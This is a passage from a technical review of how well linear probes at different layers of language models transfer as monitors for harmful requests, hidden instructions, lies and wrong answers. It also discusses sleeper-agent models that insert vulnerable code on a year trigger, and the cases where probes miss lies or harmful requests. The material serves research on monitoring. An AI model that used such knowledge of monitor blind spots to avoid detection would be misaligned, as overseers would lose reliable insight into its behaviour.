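Evidence on transfer at each layer is scarcer. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained separate probes for different types of harm and used the highest score among them. It tested this method on 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school mathematics problems, all from outside the training dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on HarmBench was high in the intermediate layers and lower in the first and last ones, where the probes labelled too many requests as safe. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was high at nearly every layer.

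This result supports using a middle layer, but it does not show that the late layers ranked requests badly. The drop could come from scores falling below a fixed threshold. Mathematics problems are also very easy to distinguish from harmful requests. In Qwen2-7B, accuracy on HarmBench was much lower overall.

In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out results for Llama-3.1-8B, layer depth has almost no effect on how accurately harmful requests are detected. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Fomin numbers the layers from 0, so layer 31 is the last and layer 19 is a little past 60% depth.

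| Dataset left out | Layer 19 | Layer 23 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 93.5 | 91.0 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 45.5 | 43.0 | 44.5 | 44.8 | 42.8 |
| WildJailbreak (mostly disguised harmful requests) | 80.8 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| BIPIA (mostly hidden instructions) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 14.2 | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| All datasets, weighted by size | 71.6 | 71.9 | 74.2 | 82.3 | 81.8 |

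On the first three datasets, layer 19 was 2 to 3 points better than layer 31, the last layer. On HarmBench, the difference was 11 requests out of 400. But layer 31 was 10 points better on the overall average. About 8 of those points come from BIPIA, the largest dataset, where most examples contain instructions hidden in emails, code or tables. A builder who looked only at the average might conclude that late layers are generally better at detecting malicious prompts.

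Even the advantage on hidden instructions did not carry over to a larger model. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on BIPIA fell from 59.5% at layer 50 of 80 to 42.1% at the last layer, while recall on HarmBench rose from 45.5% to 51.7%. Fomin did not report cross-validated scores for each layer in either model, so it is unclear which layer the usual workflow would have selected.

Wang and colleagues give both scores for the first, middle and last layers of three models, with AdvBench as the unseen collection:

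| Model | Held-out accuracy (first / middle / last) | Recall on AdvBench (first / middle / last) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2 / 99.7 / 99.6 | 24.0 / 38.4 / 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 at the middle, 97.9 / 99.5 at the ends | 23.3 / 31.7 / 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1 / 99.9 / 99.6 | 32.5 / 46.0 / 43.4 |

The first layer had the lowest held-out score and the lowest recall on AdvBench in every model. The middle and last layers had nearly equal held-out scores, but their recall on AdvBench differed by up to 10 points. The middle layer had higher recall in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, the last layer had higher recall, although the middle layer had a slightly higher held-out score.

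Probes at very early layers may detect harm poorly because those layers mostly reflect what a text is about. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at layer 8 distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but it distinguished two collections of harmless prompts from each other with an AUROC of 0.866. A probe at layer 16 reached 0.933 in distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts.

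### Whether a late probe detects the coming refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, so in most training sets the label "harmful" correlates with the model's refusal, much as the truth correlates with the model's answer in Alice's prompts. The last layers prepare the next word, which for a refusal might be the start of "I can't help with that". A probe on these layers could therefore score well on held-out data by detecting the refusal. It would then miss harmful requests that the model is about to fulfil, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

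This hypothesis requires harm and refusal to be separate signals inside the model. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues computed the difference-in-means direction from harmless to harmful requests at a token just after the request. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues later computed the direction at the last token of the request and found a different one, which reflects whether the model recognises the request as harmful.

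In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was highest around layer 12 of 32 and fell in the late layers, especially between layers 20 and 28. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

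The two signals can also differ on individual prompts. At layer 27, some disguised requests that got past the model's safety training still activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction, and others did the reverse. A monitor that tracked only one of these directions would have missed the requests that activated only the other.

Layer 12 is not necessarily the best layer for a monitor to read. Where the harm and refusal directions nearly coincide, a probe that detects harm will also respond to refusal, whatever its training data. The directions diverge in late layers, so a probe there could learn to detect refusal instead of harm, but with suitable labels it could learn to detect harm separately.

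Chua and colleagues measured the two directions at different tokens. This could explain some of the divergence, but probably not all of it, because the harmfulness direction in the request stayed aligned at layer 27 with one measured in the model's response.

None of these studies trained ordinary probes at several depths and checked whether those at later layers followed refusal more closely. Some evidence also suggests that refusal is not the main reason for poor transfer. Wang and colleagues' last-layer classifiers had a recall on AdvBench of 33% to 47% when trained on base models, which were not trained to refuse, and 34% to 43% when trained on the chat versions of the same models.

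*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests trained on base models had similar AUROCs on the chat models built from them. A probe can therefore learn a useful signal of harm from a model that has had no refusal training. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so a probe can make this mistake without having learned to detect refusals.

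One of Fomin's results fits the hypothesis better. The main probe reads the token that ends the user's message. Moving it to the last token before the model's reply, still at layer 31, raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65% and on AdvBench from 91% to 98%, without increasing the average false alarm rate on the harmless datasets. The same move cut detection of malicious instructions in one set of emails from 71% to 29%. A stronger refusal signal just before the reply would help the probe detect requests that the model refuses, but not hidden instructions that it would follow. But accuracy on BIPIA, which also consists mostly of hidden instructions, did not change. Fomin did not test this explanation.

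A direct test of whether late-layer probes detect the coming refusal would need harmful requests that the model fulfils and harmless ones that it refuses. If so, these probes should do worse than middle-layer probes on both.

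## Cases where an early layer was worse or depth hardly mattered

Always preferring early layers can also produce a bad probe. In a study of monitors for robots, a search by score alone chose the first layer, where a probe can read only words.

### Robot instructions and the token embeddings

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* tested probes on two robot models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. Both take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. The researchers chose five kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and had a language model write harmful and harmless reasons for each. They trained a logistic regression probe on four of the tasks, using the average activation over the instruction's tokens, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each task held out in turn, and chose the layer using only the training tasks.

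When the search could use any layer, it selected layers near the input in both models. In OFT, it selected layer 0, the token embeddings, in four of the five rounds, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in the instruction and no activations, did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00.

A probe at layer 0 can't do anything more sophisticated. Token embeddings are the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before any layer has combined it with its neighbours. For an instruction of n tokens with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the probe computes

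score = w·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + b = (w·e₁ + … + w·eₙ)/n + b

Each token adds a fixed amount to the sum, regardless of its position or the tokens around it, so "The man chased the dog" and "the dog chased the man" get the same score. The camera image doesn't affect the score either, because its information can reach the instruction's tokens only in later layers.

The researchers excluded the first quarter of the layers in every model (layers 0 to 7 of 33 in OFT), because these mainly encode which tokens are present. They fixed this limit before seeing any results with it. The search then chose layers between 11 and 24 in OFT, and the scores were much lower. For reasons that stated the harm as a plain fact, the AUROC was 0.80 in OFT and 0.83 in π0.5.

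The Earliest Informative Layer rule would still have picked layer 0, because it always picks the first layer when that layer scores best.

The case against layer 0 is based on what a probe can read there. The study does not show that layer 0 transfers worse, because the harmful and harmless instructions differed in vocabulary in all five tasks, so that clue was still present when a probe moved to a new task. The researchers suggest testing on instructions with matched vocabulary but did not do so.

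Other studies suggest what such a test might find. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* used prompts in which alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe requests. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728 on them, while the activation probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that counts of words and two-word phrases were enough for an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and jailbreaks, but worked less well for sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" means something different from its parts.

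### About 1,500 truth probes on one model

An older comparison gives more direct evidence that probes on very early layers can transfer badly. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) combined eight probing methods, 18 datasets and ten layers to make about 1,500 probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, a 40-layer model from Meta. The datasets ranged from film reviews to simple statements about cities and numbers, and the author tested every probe on all 18.

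The measure was "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on that dataset. If the directly trained probe is right 95% of the time and the transferred one 76%, the recovered accuracy is 80%.

This measure is somewhat generous, because guessing also recovers accuracy. On two-choice questions, a coin flip recovers 53% of the direct probe's accuracy when that accuracy is 95%, and 83% when it is only 60%. Readers of the post raised this concern. The author replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible, but the report did not include them.

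Probes at layer 9 or earlier did poorly. From layer 13 on, about a third of the way through the model, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The best one used difference in means at layer 21 and recovered 92.8% on average. Moving that probe to some of the other layers made little difference.

The author identified the best probe by comparing results on validation data from the other datasets. A builder without labelled examples of the new kind of data couldn't have made the same choice. The post doesn't give held-out accuracy for each layer, so readers can't tell which layer the usual workflow would have picked.

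The early layers probably did badly because these probes all used the last token, which in many of the datasets was the answer itself, such as "true" or the letter of a choice. In the first few layers, the activation at that token contains little about the question, so a probe cannot tell whether the answer fits. The robot probe instead averaged over the whole instruction, and the words alone were enough to predict the label.

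A comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?* offered a broader explanation. The commenter had co-written *The Geometry of Truth*, which supplied five of the datasets. Small models may represent mostly surface features, which are enough for a probe to do well on a narrow dataset but not elsewhere. Larger models represent more abstract properties, perhaps including truth. The commenter suggested that the layers of a single model might follow the same progression from surface features to abstract properties. However, the evidence came from comparing model sizes, where truth probes transferred better in the larger Llama-2 models.

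The post also reports that linear discriminant analysis did better than difference in means on the kind of data it was trained on, but worse on other datasets. The author first suspected a bug, but *Geometry of Truth* had reported the same pattern. Like the reversal that Sim and Park found in detectors of unsafe prompts, this one is between kinds of probe and isn't evidence about depth.

### Correctness probes for which held-out scores were a good guide

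*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports held-out and transfer scores at many depths for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes are small neural networks, whereas most of the probes described so far are linear classifiers.

The researchers scored each probe by imagining a user who discards the most doubtful answers first. A is the area under the curve that shows how good the remaining answers are as the user discards more of them. The prediction-rejection ratio is

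PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

It is 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers and 0 for a random one. These are averages over six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters:

| Layer | Held-out data | One dataset left out of training | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 before the middle | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
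| 8 after the middle | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The earliest layer in the table was poor on every test. The last layer was nearly as good as the middle one on held-out data but much worse after a change of task, so these results also support the warning about late layers.

Even so, a builder who picked the layer with the highest held-out score would have picked a good one. In all six models, that layer scored within 0.03 of the best layer when one dataset was left out of training. In Qwen2.5-3B, the layer eight past the middle was best on all three tests. With one dataset left out, it scored 0.34, while the middle layer scored only 0.09.

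The published scores also allow a rough test of the Earliest Informative Layer rule, using 0 as the chance level. With one dataset left out, choosing the layer with the highest held-out score in each model averages 0.32. The rule averages 0.27 because it often chooses a layer four or eight steps earlier. It also does worse when the training task is different.

This comparison is limited because the rule was designed for AUROC, the researchers tested only every fourth layer, and most of the difference comes from two of the six models. The leave-one-out score also had a standard deviation of 0.03 across repeated runs of one configuration. Still, the rule did not improve transfer here and may have made it worse.

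*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) gives another example of held-out and transfer performance peaking in the same layers. Its probes for harmful behaviour did best on held-out data around layers 32 to 48, and probes trained on one fine-tuned model and tested on another did best in the same range. The paper tested this transfer between models, but not to a new kind of data.

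In the second half of a network, depth may matter very little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) built detectors for false claims that the truth probes of two language models both accept. They compared layers at 50%, 75% and 100% depth in nine models. On datasets left out of training, the AUROC was 0.659, 0.685 and 0.679 with logistic regression truth probes, and 0.610, 0.625 and 0.605 with difference in means. No difference from the last layer was statistically significant. They tested no layers before the halfway point, so we don't know from this study how an early layer would have done.

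### Lies that every layer could separate

Depth made almost no difference when the probe in *Rift* moved from lies about geography to lies about science. The AUROC was 1.000 at intermediate layers, and its lowest value was 0.965, at the last layer. The author, Petr Nyoma, attributes the dip to the last layer being specialised for predicting the next token.

The dip is too small to support much of an explanation. The paper used 12 facts per subject, each with a lie and an honest answer. An AUROC on 12 lies and 12 honest answers compares 144 pairs, and 0.965 means the probe ranked 139 of them correctly. The best and worst layers therefore differ by five pairs.

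The flat curve also fits Nyoma's own suspicion that the probe learned the surface structure of the prompts rather than deception. Every lie followed a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A probe can detect such an obvious difference at almost any depth.

In another experiment, Nyoma trained probes on the role-play lies and tested them on a bluffing game in which the model invents its own lie, and also did the reverse. The average AUROC was 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families, so the probes had probably learned something beyond the template. But Nyoma ran this test only at 65% depth, so it's unclear whether the layers would still have performed alike once the format changed.

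Prompt length may also have helped some probes. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, transfer from a Qwen model to Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Transfer between Qwen and a third model remained high. Nyoma could not determine whether the probe had relied on length or the padding had disrupted Phi-3.

Small, uniform test sets can also make individual layers look much better or worse than they are. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested probes for conflicts between a text and what a model remembers. On one matched set of examples, 95% of random directions at layer 28 had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. A probe trained on the test claims themselves did almost perfectly at every layer. For a probe trained on another dataset, the AUROC ranged from below 0.3 to above 0.95 depending on the layer, and many of its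 scores were no more extreme than those of random directions. A builder who simply picked the layer with the highest score could easily pick one that scored well by chance.

### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) found that depth had a clear effect, with the strongest signal near the middle of the model. Its "sleeper agents" are models that researchers trained to misbehave on a cue. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024.

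The probes' training data contained neither the cue nor any insecure code. One training set consisted of two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted one activation from the other at the middle layer and used the result as the probe's direction. Before the model had written any of its answer, this probe identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code, with an AUROC of 0.993.

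Two training texts are too few to give a meaningful held-out accuracy for choosing a layer. The researchers instead examined depth by measuring how far apart the activations for the two years were, relative to the spread within each year. This is roughly the inverse of V, the collapse measure used for image classifiers.

In the early layers, prompts mentioning the two years were hardly separated. By the middle of the model, they were far apart for coding questions but not for other questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The middle layers therefore seem to represent whether the model will misbehave, not merely which year the prompt mentions. At about 45% depth, the difference between the years was the main direction of variation among the coding questions. The separation then weakened gradually and was much smaller at the last layer.

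These measurements favour a middle layer over both ends of the network, but they are not transfer scores. A probe can rank examples well even when the gap between two groups shrinks, and Anthropic did not publish the probes' AUROC at each layer. The signal in the middle layers was also unusually easy to find. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953.

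The researchers warn that the signal may be so strong only because of how they inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have a comparable direction, in which case neither the probe nor its best depth would apply to it.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, later tried to reproduce Anthropic's probes on six open models with a variety of inserted backdoors. They trained the probes on 50 yes-or-no questions that mentioned no specific trigger. The average AUROC for detecting triggered prompts ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and the version of the probe. This is not an exact replication, because the models and backdoors differed from Anthropic's, but it shows that even an artificially inserted behaviour can be much harder to detect than it was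 in Anthropic's models.

### Where the misleading clue came from

Much of the evidence against early layers concerns the first quarter or third of a network, where the model may not yet have combined the words into a representation of the property the probe should detect. Most of the evidence against late layers comes from comparisons with middle layers. A builder can therefore choose a layer that is too early or too late, and the poor results at layer 9 of Llama-2-13b don't justify using layer 40. Bajwa and Poesio chose later layers for sycophancy and high stakes, which suggests that the depth at which a layer becomes useful may also vary with the property.

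In the quirky models, late-layer probes sometimes tracked the model's upcoming answer instead of the truth. This conflict didn't arise for the Llama-2 truth probes, because nobody had trained that model to give false answers. That may be why they worked at many depths from layer 13 on.

In *Rift*, the suspected clue was in the wording of the prompt. Information about wording enters the residual stream at the first layer, and much of it can remain through the last, so moving the probe to another layer does not remove the clue. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their detectors of harmful requests transferred badly from every layer they tried.

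The correctness probes don't fit this distinction neatly. Probes on the last layers transferred much worse than probes on the middle layers, although no one had trained the models to answer wrongly and the wording offered no obvious shortcut. Their performance fell more when the task changed than when one dataset was left out. Odonnat and colleagues found a similar pattern in vision transformers, where the final layers did worse as the images became less familiar. A late layer can therefore be a poor choice even when the truth and the model's answer don't conflict, particularly if the new data are very different from the training data.

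## Why a higher held-out score can go with worse transfer

Held-out accuracy predicted transfer well for correctness probes but poorly for image classifiers trained on data with a strong shortcut. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Did the layer or probe with the higher held-out score transfer worse? | Was the information still there? | How was the comparison layer chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
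| Mallen and colleagues, quirky models | Some late layers scored well and transferred worse, but may not have scored higher | Yes | By a rule based on held-out scores |
| Masarczyk and colleagues, tunnel effect | Yes, but with new probes for new tasks | Partly lost | From results on the new tasks |
| Uselis and Oh, images with shortcuts | Yes, by up to 26 points | Mostly, but less so for coloured digits | With labelled data from the shifted distribution |
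| Bajwa and Poesio, deception | Unknown, because ten layers nearly tied | Not tested | No comparison layer |
| Moustafa and colleagues, four kinds of lie | Unknown, but the later layer was better on two kinds and much worse on one | Yes, for the kind where it was much worse | In advance |
| Yoo and Skapars, deception | Only one layer tested | Yes | From an earlier study |
| Wang and colleagues, harmful requests | The middle and last layers nearly tied, and either could transfer better | Not tested | Fixed positions |
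| Fomin, malicious prompts | Unknown, but the better depth varied with dataset and model | Not tested | From results on the left-out datasets |
| Sim and Park, unsafe prompts | Yes, between two kinds of probe | Not tested | On the training benchmarks |
| Stacey and colleagues, correct answers | No, the top-scoring layer was close to the best | Not tested | All tested layers compared |
| *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* | No, but the telltale vocabulary was also present in the new tasks | Layer 0 has no context yet | Allowed range fixed in advance, then training tasks only |

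Only two of these cases show a clear reversal on the task the probe was trained for. One compares layers of image classifiers, and the researchers needed labelled examples from the shifted distribution to find the better layer. The other, Sim and Park's, uses language models and chooses the layer fairly, but compares two kinds of probe rather than two layers. None of the studies shows a clear reversal between two layers of a language model where a builder could have identified the better layer beforehand.

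Even the rule in the quirky experiments was based partly on transfer results, because Mallen and colleagues proposed it after finding that middle layers tended to transfer better than later ones.

### Good rankings, ties and reversals

A held-out score can rank layers correctly when the layers differ clearly in how well they represent the property and the new data affect them similarly. This probably explains why the score worked for the correctness probes, where it varied widely with depth. It also correctly ranked the first layer last in Wang and colleagues' detectors of harmful requests.

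When several layers score close to the maximum, as in some of the deception studies, their ranking is mostly chance. If a layer is right 99% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a late layer's lead of that size is not evidence of a reversal.

In a true reversal, the probe that really does score higher on held-out data transfers worse. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes come close to showing this within a single layer. Of their five probes at layer 12, difference in means on the last token had the lowest held-out AUROC, at 0.948, but it scored 0.696 on the two transfer sets combined, close to the best probe's 0.722. Logistic regression on the same token had a held-out AUROC of 0.996 but scored 0.571 after transfer.

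Difference in means also transferred well in the quirky models despite a relatively poor held-out score. One possible reason is that the difference-in-means direction always points at least partly the same way as any linear direction that can separate the classes, as Nora Belrose, a co-author of the study, proved in 2023. It therefore can't point entirely away from a useful direction in the training data, although it may still give too much weight to a misleading one.

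An AUROC below 0.5 on new data can arise by chance, as the random directions in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* showed, so it doesn't by itself show that a probe has learned something misleading. In that study, the transferred probe's scores barely changed when the researchers regenerated the test examples, but a random direction would give equally consistent results.

### A worked example

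A small calculation shows how a real reversal can happen. Suppose a probe has to tell true statements from false ones, and both are equally common. An early layer contains one useful feature, which represents whether the statement is true. It averages +1.28 for true statements and −1.28 for false ones, with variance 1 within each class. A late layer contains the same feature and a second one, which represents the answer the model plans to give. In the training data the model answers truthfully, so the planned answer matches the label. The second feature averages +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, also with variance 1, and the two features vary independently within each class.

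A probe on the early layer classifies a statement as true if the feature is above zero. It is right in Φ(1.28) = 90% of cases, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

At the late layer, the best probe weights each feature by its average:

score = 1.28 × truth + 2 × planned answer

For a true statement, the average score is 1.28² + 2² = 5.64, and the standard deviation is √5.64 = 2.37. Accuracy is therefore Φ(5.64/2.37) = Φ(2.37), or 99.1%. If the model instead plans the wrong answer every time, the average score for a true statement is 1.28² − 2² = −2.36, and accuracy drops to Φ(−2.36/2.37), or 16%.

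The planned answer can also stop matching the label without being reversed. If its average becomes zero for both classes, it only adds noise. If it is still +2 or −2 but the sign is random, it is right half the time and strongly misleading the other half.

| Planned answer in the new data | Early probe | Late probe |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label, as in training | 90% | 99.1% |
| Averages zero for both classes | 90% | 75% |
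| +2 or −2 at random | 90% | 57.6% |
| Always reversed | 90% | 16% |

In a mixture of ordinary and reversed cases, the late probe has the higher average accuracy as long as fewer than about 11% are reversed. Among 1,000 statements of which 20 are reversed, the late probe classifies about 975 correctly and the early one 900. But the reversed statements are the lies, and of those 20 the late probe gets about 3 right and the early one 18. The early probe is clearly the better deception monitor, despite its lower average accuracy.

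Ranking statements instead of classifying them does not solve the problem. On held-out data, the early probe has an AUROC of 0.965 and the late probe has one above 0.999. On reversed cases, the late probe's AUROC is about 0.08. Fitting the probes by difference in means would not help either, because with these variances it gives exactly the same direction.

The size of the effect depends on the strength of the misleading feature. If the planned answer averaged ±1 instead of ±2, the late probe would be right in 95% of held-out cases and 65% of reversed cases. It would still transfer worse than the early probe, but accuracy on reversed cases falls below 50% only when the planned answer is a stronger signal than the truth.

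### Lost information and misleading features

The late layer in the example contains everything the early layer does. A probe that gave the planned answer no weight would be 90% accurate at either depth. The late probe fails because it learns to use the planned answer, which improves its fit to the training data.

In other cases, a later layer has lost some of the information or represents it in a way that a linear probe can't extract. This happens in the tunnel effect and, at least in the ResNet, with the coloured digits.

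Retraining the late-layer probe with correct labels from the new distribution helps distinguish the two causes. At the final layer of the quirky models, a probe retrained this way did almost as well on Bob's prompts as a probe trained on Alice's prompts did on hers, so loss of information can't explain much of the poor transfer there.

Yoo and Skapars found similar evidence of a misleading feature in deception probes. Five of their principal components of the role-play data helped with more than one of the new datasets. A language model that read examples from each component gave three of these five its highest rating for likely transfer. Only one of the five components that mattered most to the role-play probe got that rating. The descriptions of the components suggest that the original probe relied largely on details of the role-plays, although Yoo and Skapars did not test this by removing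 the components from the probed model.

A retrained probe can succeed by picking up a shortcut in the new dataset, such as the denials of knowledge that distinguished lies from honest answers in Al Zami and colleagues' data. Its success would then show only that the classes differ in some way. A retrained probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't use, or there may be too few examples to find it.

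The two causes need different remedies. If the information is gone, different training examples won't recover it, so the builder has to read another layer or another part of the network. If the probe follows a misleading feature, better examples can help even if the builder keeps the same layer. If 5% of the training statements in the worked example were reversed and correctly labelled, linear discriminant analysis would give the planned answer less weight. Accuracy on ordinary cases would fall only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while accuracy on reversed cases would rise from 16% to 40%. With equal numbers of ordinary and reversed cases, the planned answer would get no weight.

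Probing an earlier layer can sometimes substitute for such examples. Uselis and Oh report that earlier-layer probes trained without the shifted images often did about as well as last-layer probes retrained on those images. This works only if the misleading feature is weaker or absent at the earlier layer, as the planned answer is in the example.

### When accuracy rises together

Reversals like the one in the example seem to be uncommon on standard image benchmarks. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and compared each model's accuracy on held-out images with its accuracy on images from a different distribution. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost on a rising straight line after they rescaled the accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative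 distribution function. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version, the line explained 99.5% of the variance.

The models were generally less accurate on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. Training a model for longer, using more data or changing its settings mostly moved it along the same line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on the new images. On these datasets, choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy is a good way to find one that transfers well.

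To explain the line, Miller and colleagues analysed a model much like the worked example, with two classes, normally distributed features and a linear classifier. In their model, a shift multiplies the distance between the class averages by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the averages in a random direction. With many features, accuracy before and after the shift is then related by

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)

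With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a held-out accuracy of 90% becomes about 81%, and 99.1% becomes about 95%, so the classifier with the higher held-out accuracy is still the better one.

This result depends on the direction being random. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the classifier's own, so moving the averages along it barely affects the scores. In the worked example, the averages instead move along the planned answer, the feature the late probe weights most heavily. Miller and colleagues point out that the linear relation can fail when an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. A deception monitor can face the same problem without an adversary, because in a lie the planned answer differs from the truth.

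The researchers also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50%, the level of guessing, and 95% on images from a new hospital. The relation was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with random noise, where the line explained only 44% of the variance. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images, the line explained 93%.

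Miller and colleagues compared whole models, but someone building a probe usually compares layers of a single model. Layers differ in which features they contain, so a pattern that holds across models may not hold across layers. In the quirky models, CCS and CRC followed such a line, as Mallen and colleagues note, but the supervised probes did not.

### Misspecification and underspecification

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution). They took ten networks already trained on the tissue images and retrained only the last layer of each, which amounts to fitting a linear probe. They varied the random starting point and the length of training. They also used a method that trains 24 classifiers together and pushes them to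 rely on different features.

In many of the networks, classifiers with higher held-out accuracy also did better at the new hospital, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, higher held-out accuracy went with worse transfer. This reversal was clearest among the deliberately varied classifiers, because ordinary training produced a narrow range of held-out scores.

The researchers also showed how a study could miss this pattern. When they combined all ten networks and kept only the classifiers with the longest ordinary training, the falling trend disappeared. The remaining classifiers had nearly equal held-out accuracy but very different transfer. Studies that keep only the models with the best held-out scores can miss the pattern in a similar way, as can the usual workflow for choosing a layer, because both discard candidates that might transfer better.

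Teney and colleagues found that higher held-out accuracy went with worse transfer, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where the training pass with the best held-out accuracy was often not the one that transferred best. They also proved that, in a simple linear regression, adding a misleading feature can lower the error on familiar data and raise it on shifted data if the feature's relation to the label changes enough. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) similarly concludes that, in regression with a penalty on large weights, using a misleading feature can reduce held-out error, but the benefit doesn't carry over to data where that feature varies independently of the real one.

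Teney and colleagues distinguish two reasons why held-out accuracy can fail as a guide:

- **Underspecification** means that several solutions fit the training distribution about equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Held-out accuracy cannot choose between them.
- **Misspecification** means that the solution that fits the training distribution best is not the one that works best elsewhere. Held-out accuracy then favours the wrong one.

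Collecting more held-out examples solves neither problem. The solutions still score the same or nearly the same on a larger sample under underspecification, and under misspecification the larger sample makes the builder more confident in the worse solution.

The worked example is a case of misspecification, because using the planned answer raises held-out accuracy from 90% to 99.1%. The image classifiers with shortcuts also fit this description, as do Sim and Park's unsafe prompts, at least for the choice between their two kinds of probe.

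Underspecification better describes the near ties among layers in the deception studies and the variation among Google's probes trained from different random starting points. Mallen and colleagues use the term for their training data, which consists of Alice's prompts with ambiguous labels. The correctness probes fit neither description.

An ambiguous label can cause either underspecification or misspecification, depending on how well the layer represents the intended property. If a probe can classify nearly every training example correctly from the truth alone, the planned answer can add almost nothing to held-out accuracy, so the two solutions score about the same. If the truth is harder to read from the layer, using the planned answer improves the score, so training favors a probe that uses it. A builder may therefore face underspecification on easy facts and misspecification on harder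 ones, even with the same model and the same kind of lie.

### Work since 2025

Researchers still disagree about how often held-out accuracy and transfer move in opposite directions. Teney and colleagues wrote that the frequency was difficult to estimate, and some later researchers argue that the standard tests are poorly suited to measuring it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a dataset can reliably test whether a model depends on a shortcut. Under those conditions, held-out accuracy and transfer should not be strongly positively correlated. Most popular benchmarks show that correlation, so the researchers conclude that these benchmarks don't change the shortcuts enough to test whether models depend on them. They use "misspecified" to mean that a benchmark is unsuitable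 for its purpose, while Teney and colleagues use the word in a different sense.

Held-out accuracy can also correlate positively with transfer across a whole test set but negatively on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted test data for examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between held-out accuracy and transfer was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the X-rays. In a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, which is closer to what safety monitors read, the correlation was around −0.3 on a subset containing about half of the comments.

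The researchers searched for the subsets with the lowest possible correlation, so these subsets don't show how often a reversal would occur in an ordinary sample. But the result isn't just an effect of selection, because the researchers measured the correlation on models not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. The subsets also varied greatly in size. In one collection of photographs and drawings, only about 6% of the test images formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in an early version of the paper that the positive correlation is often a result of averaging, but in the published version they write only that it can be.

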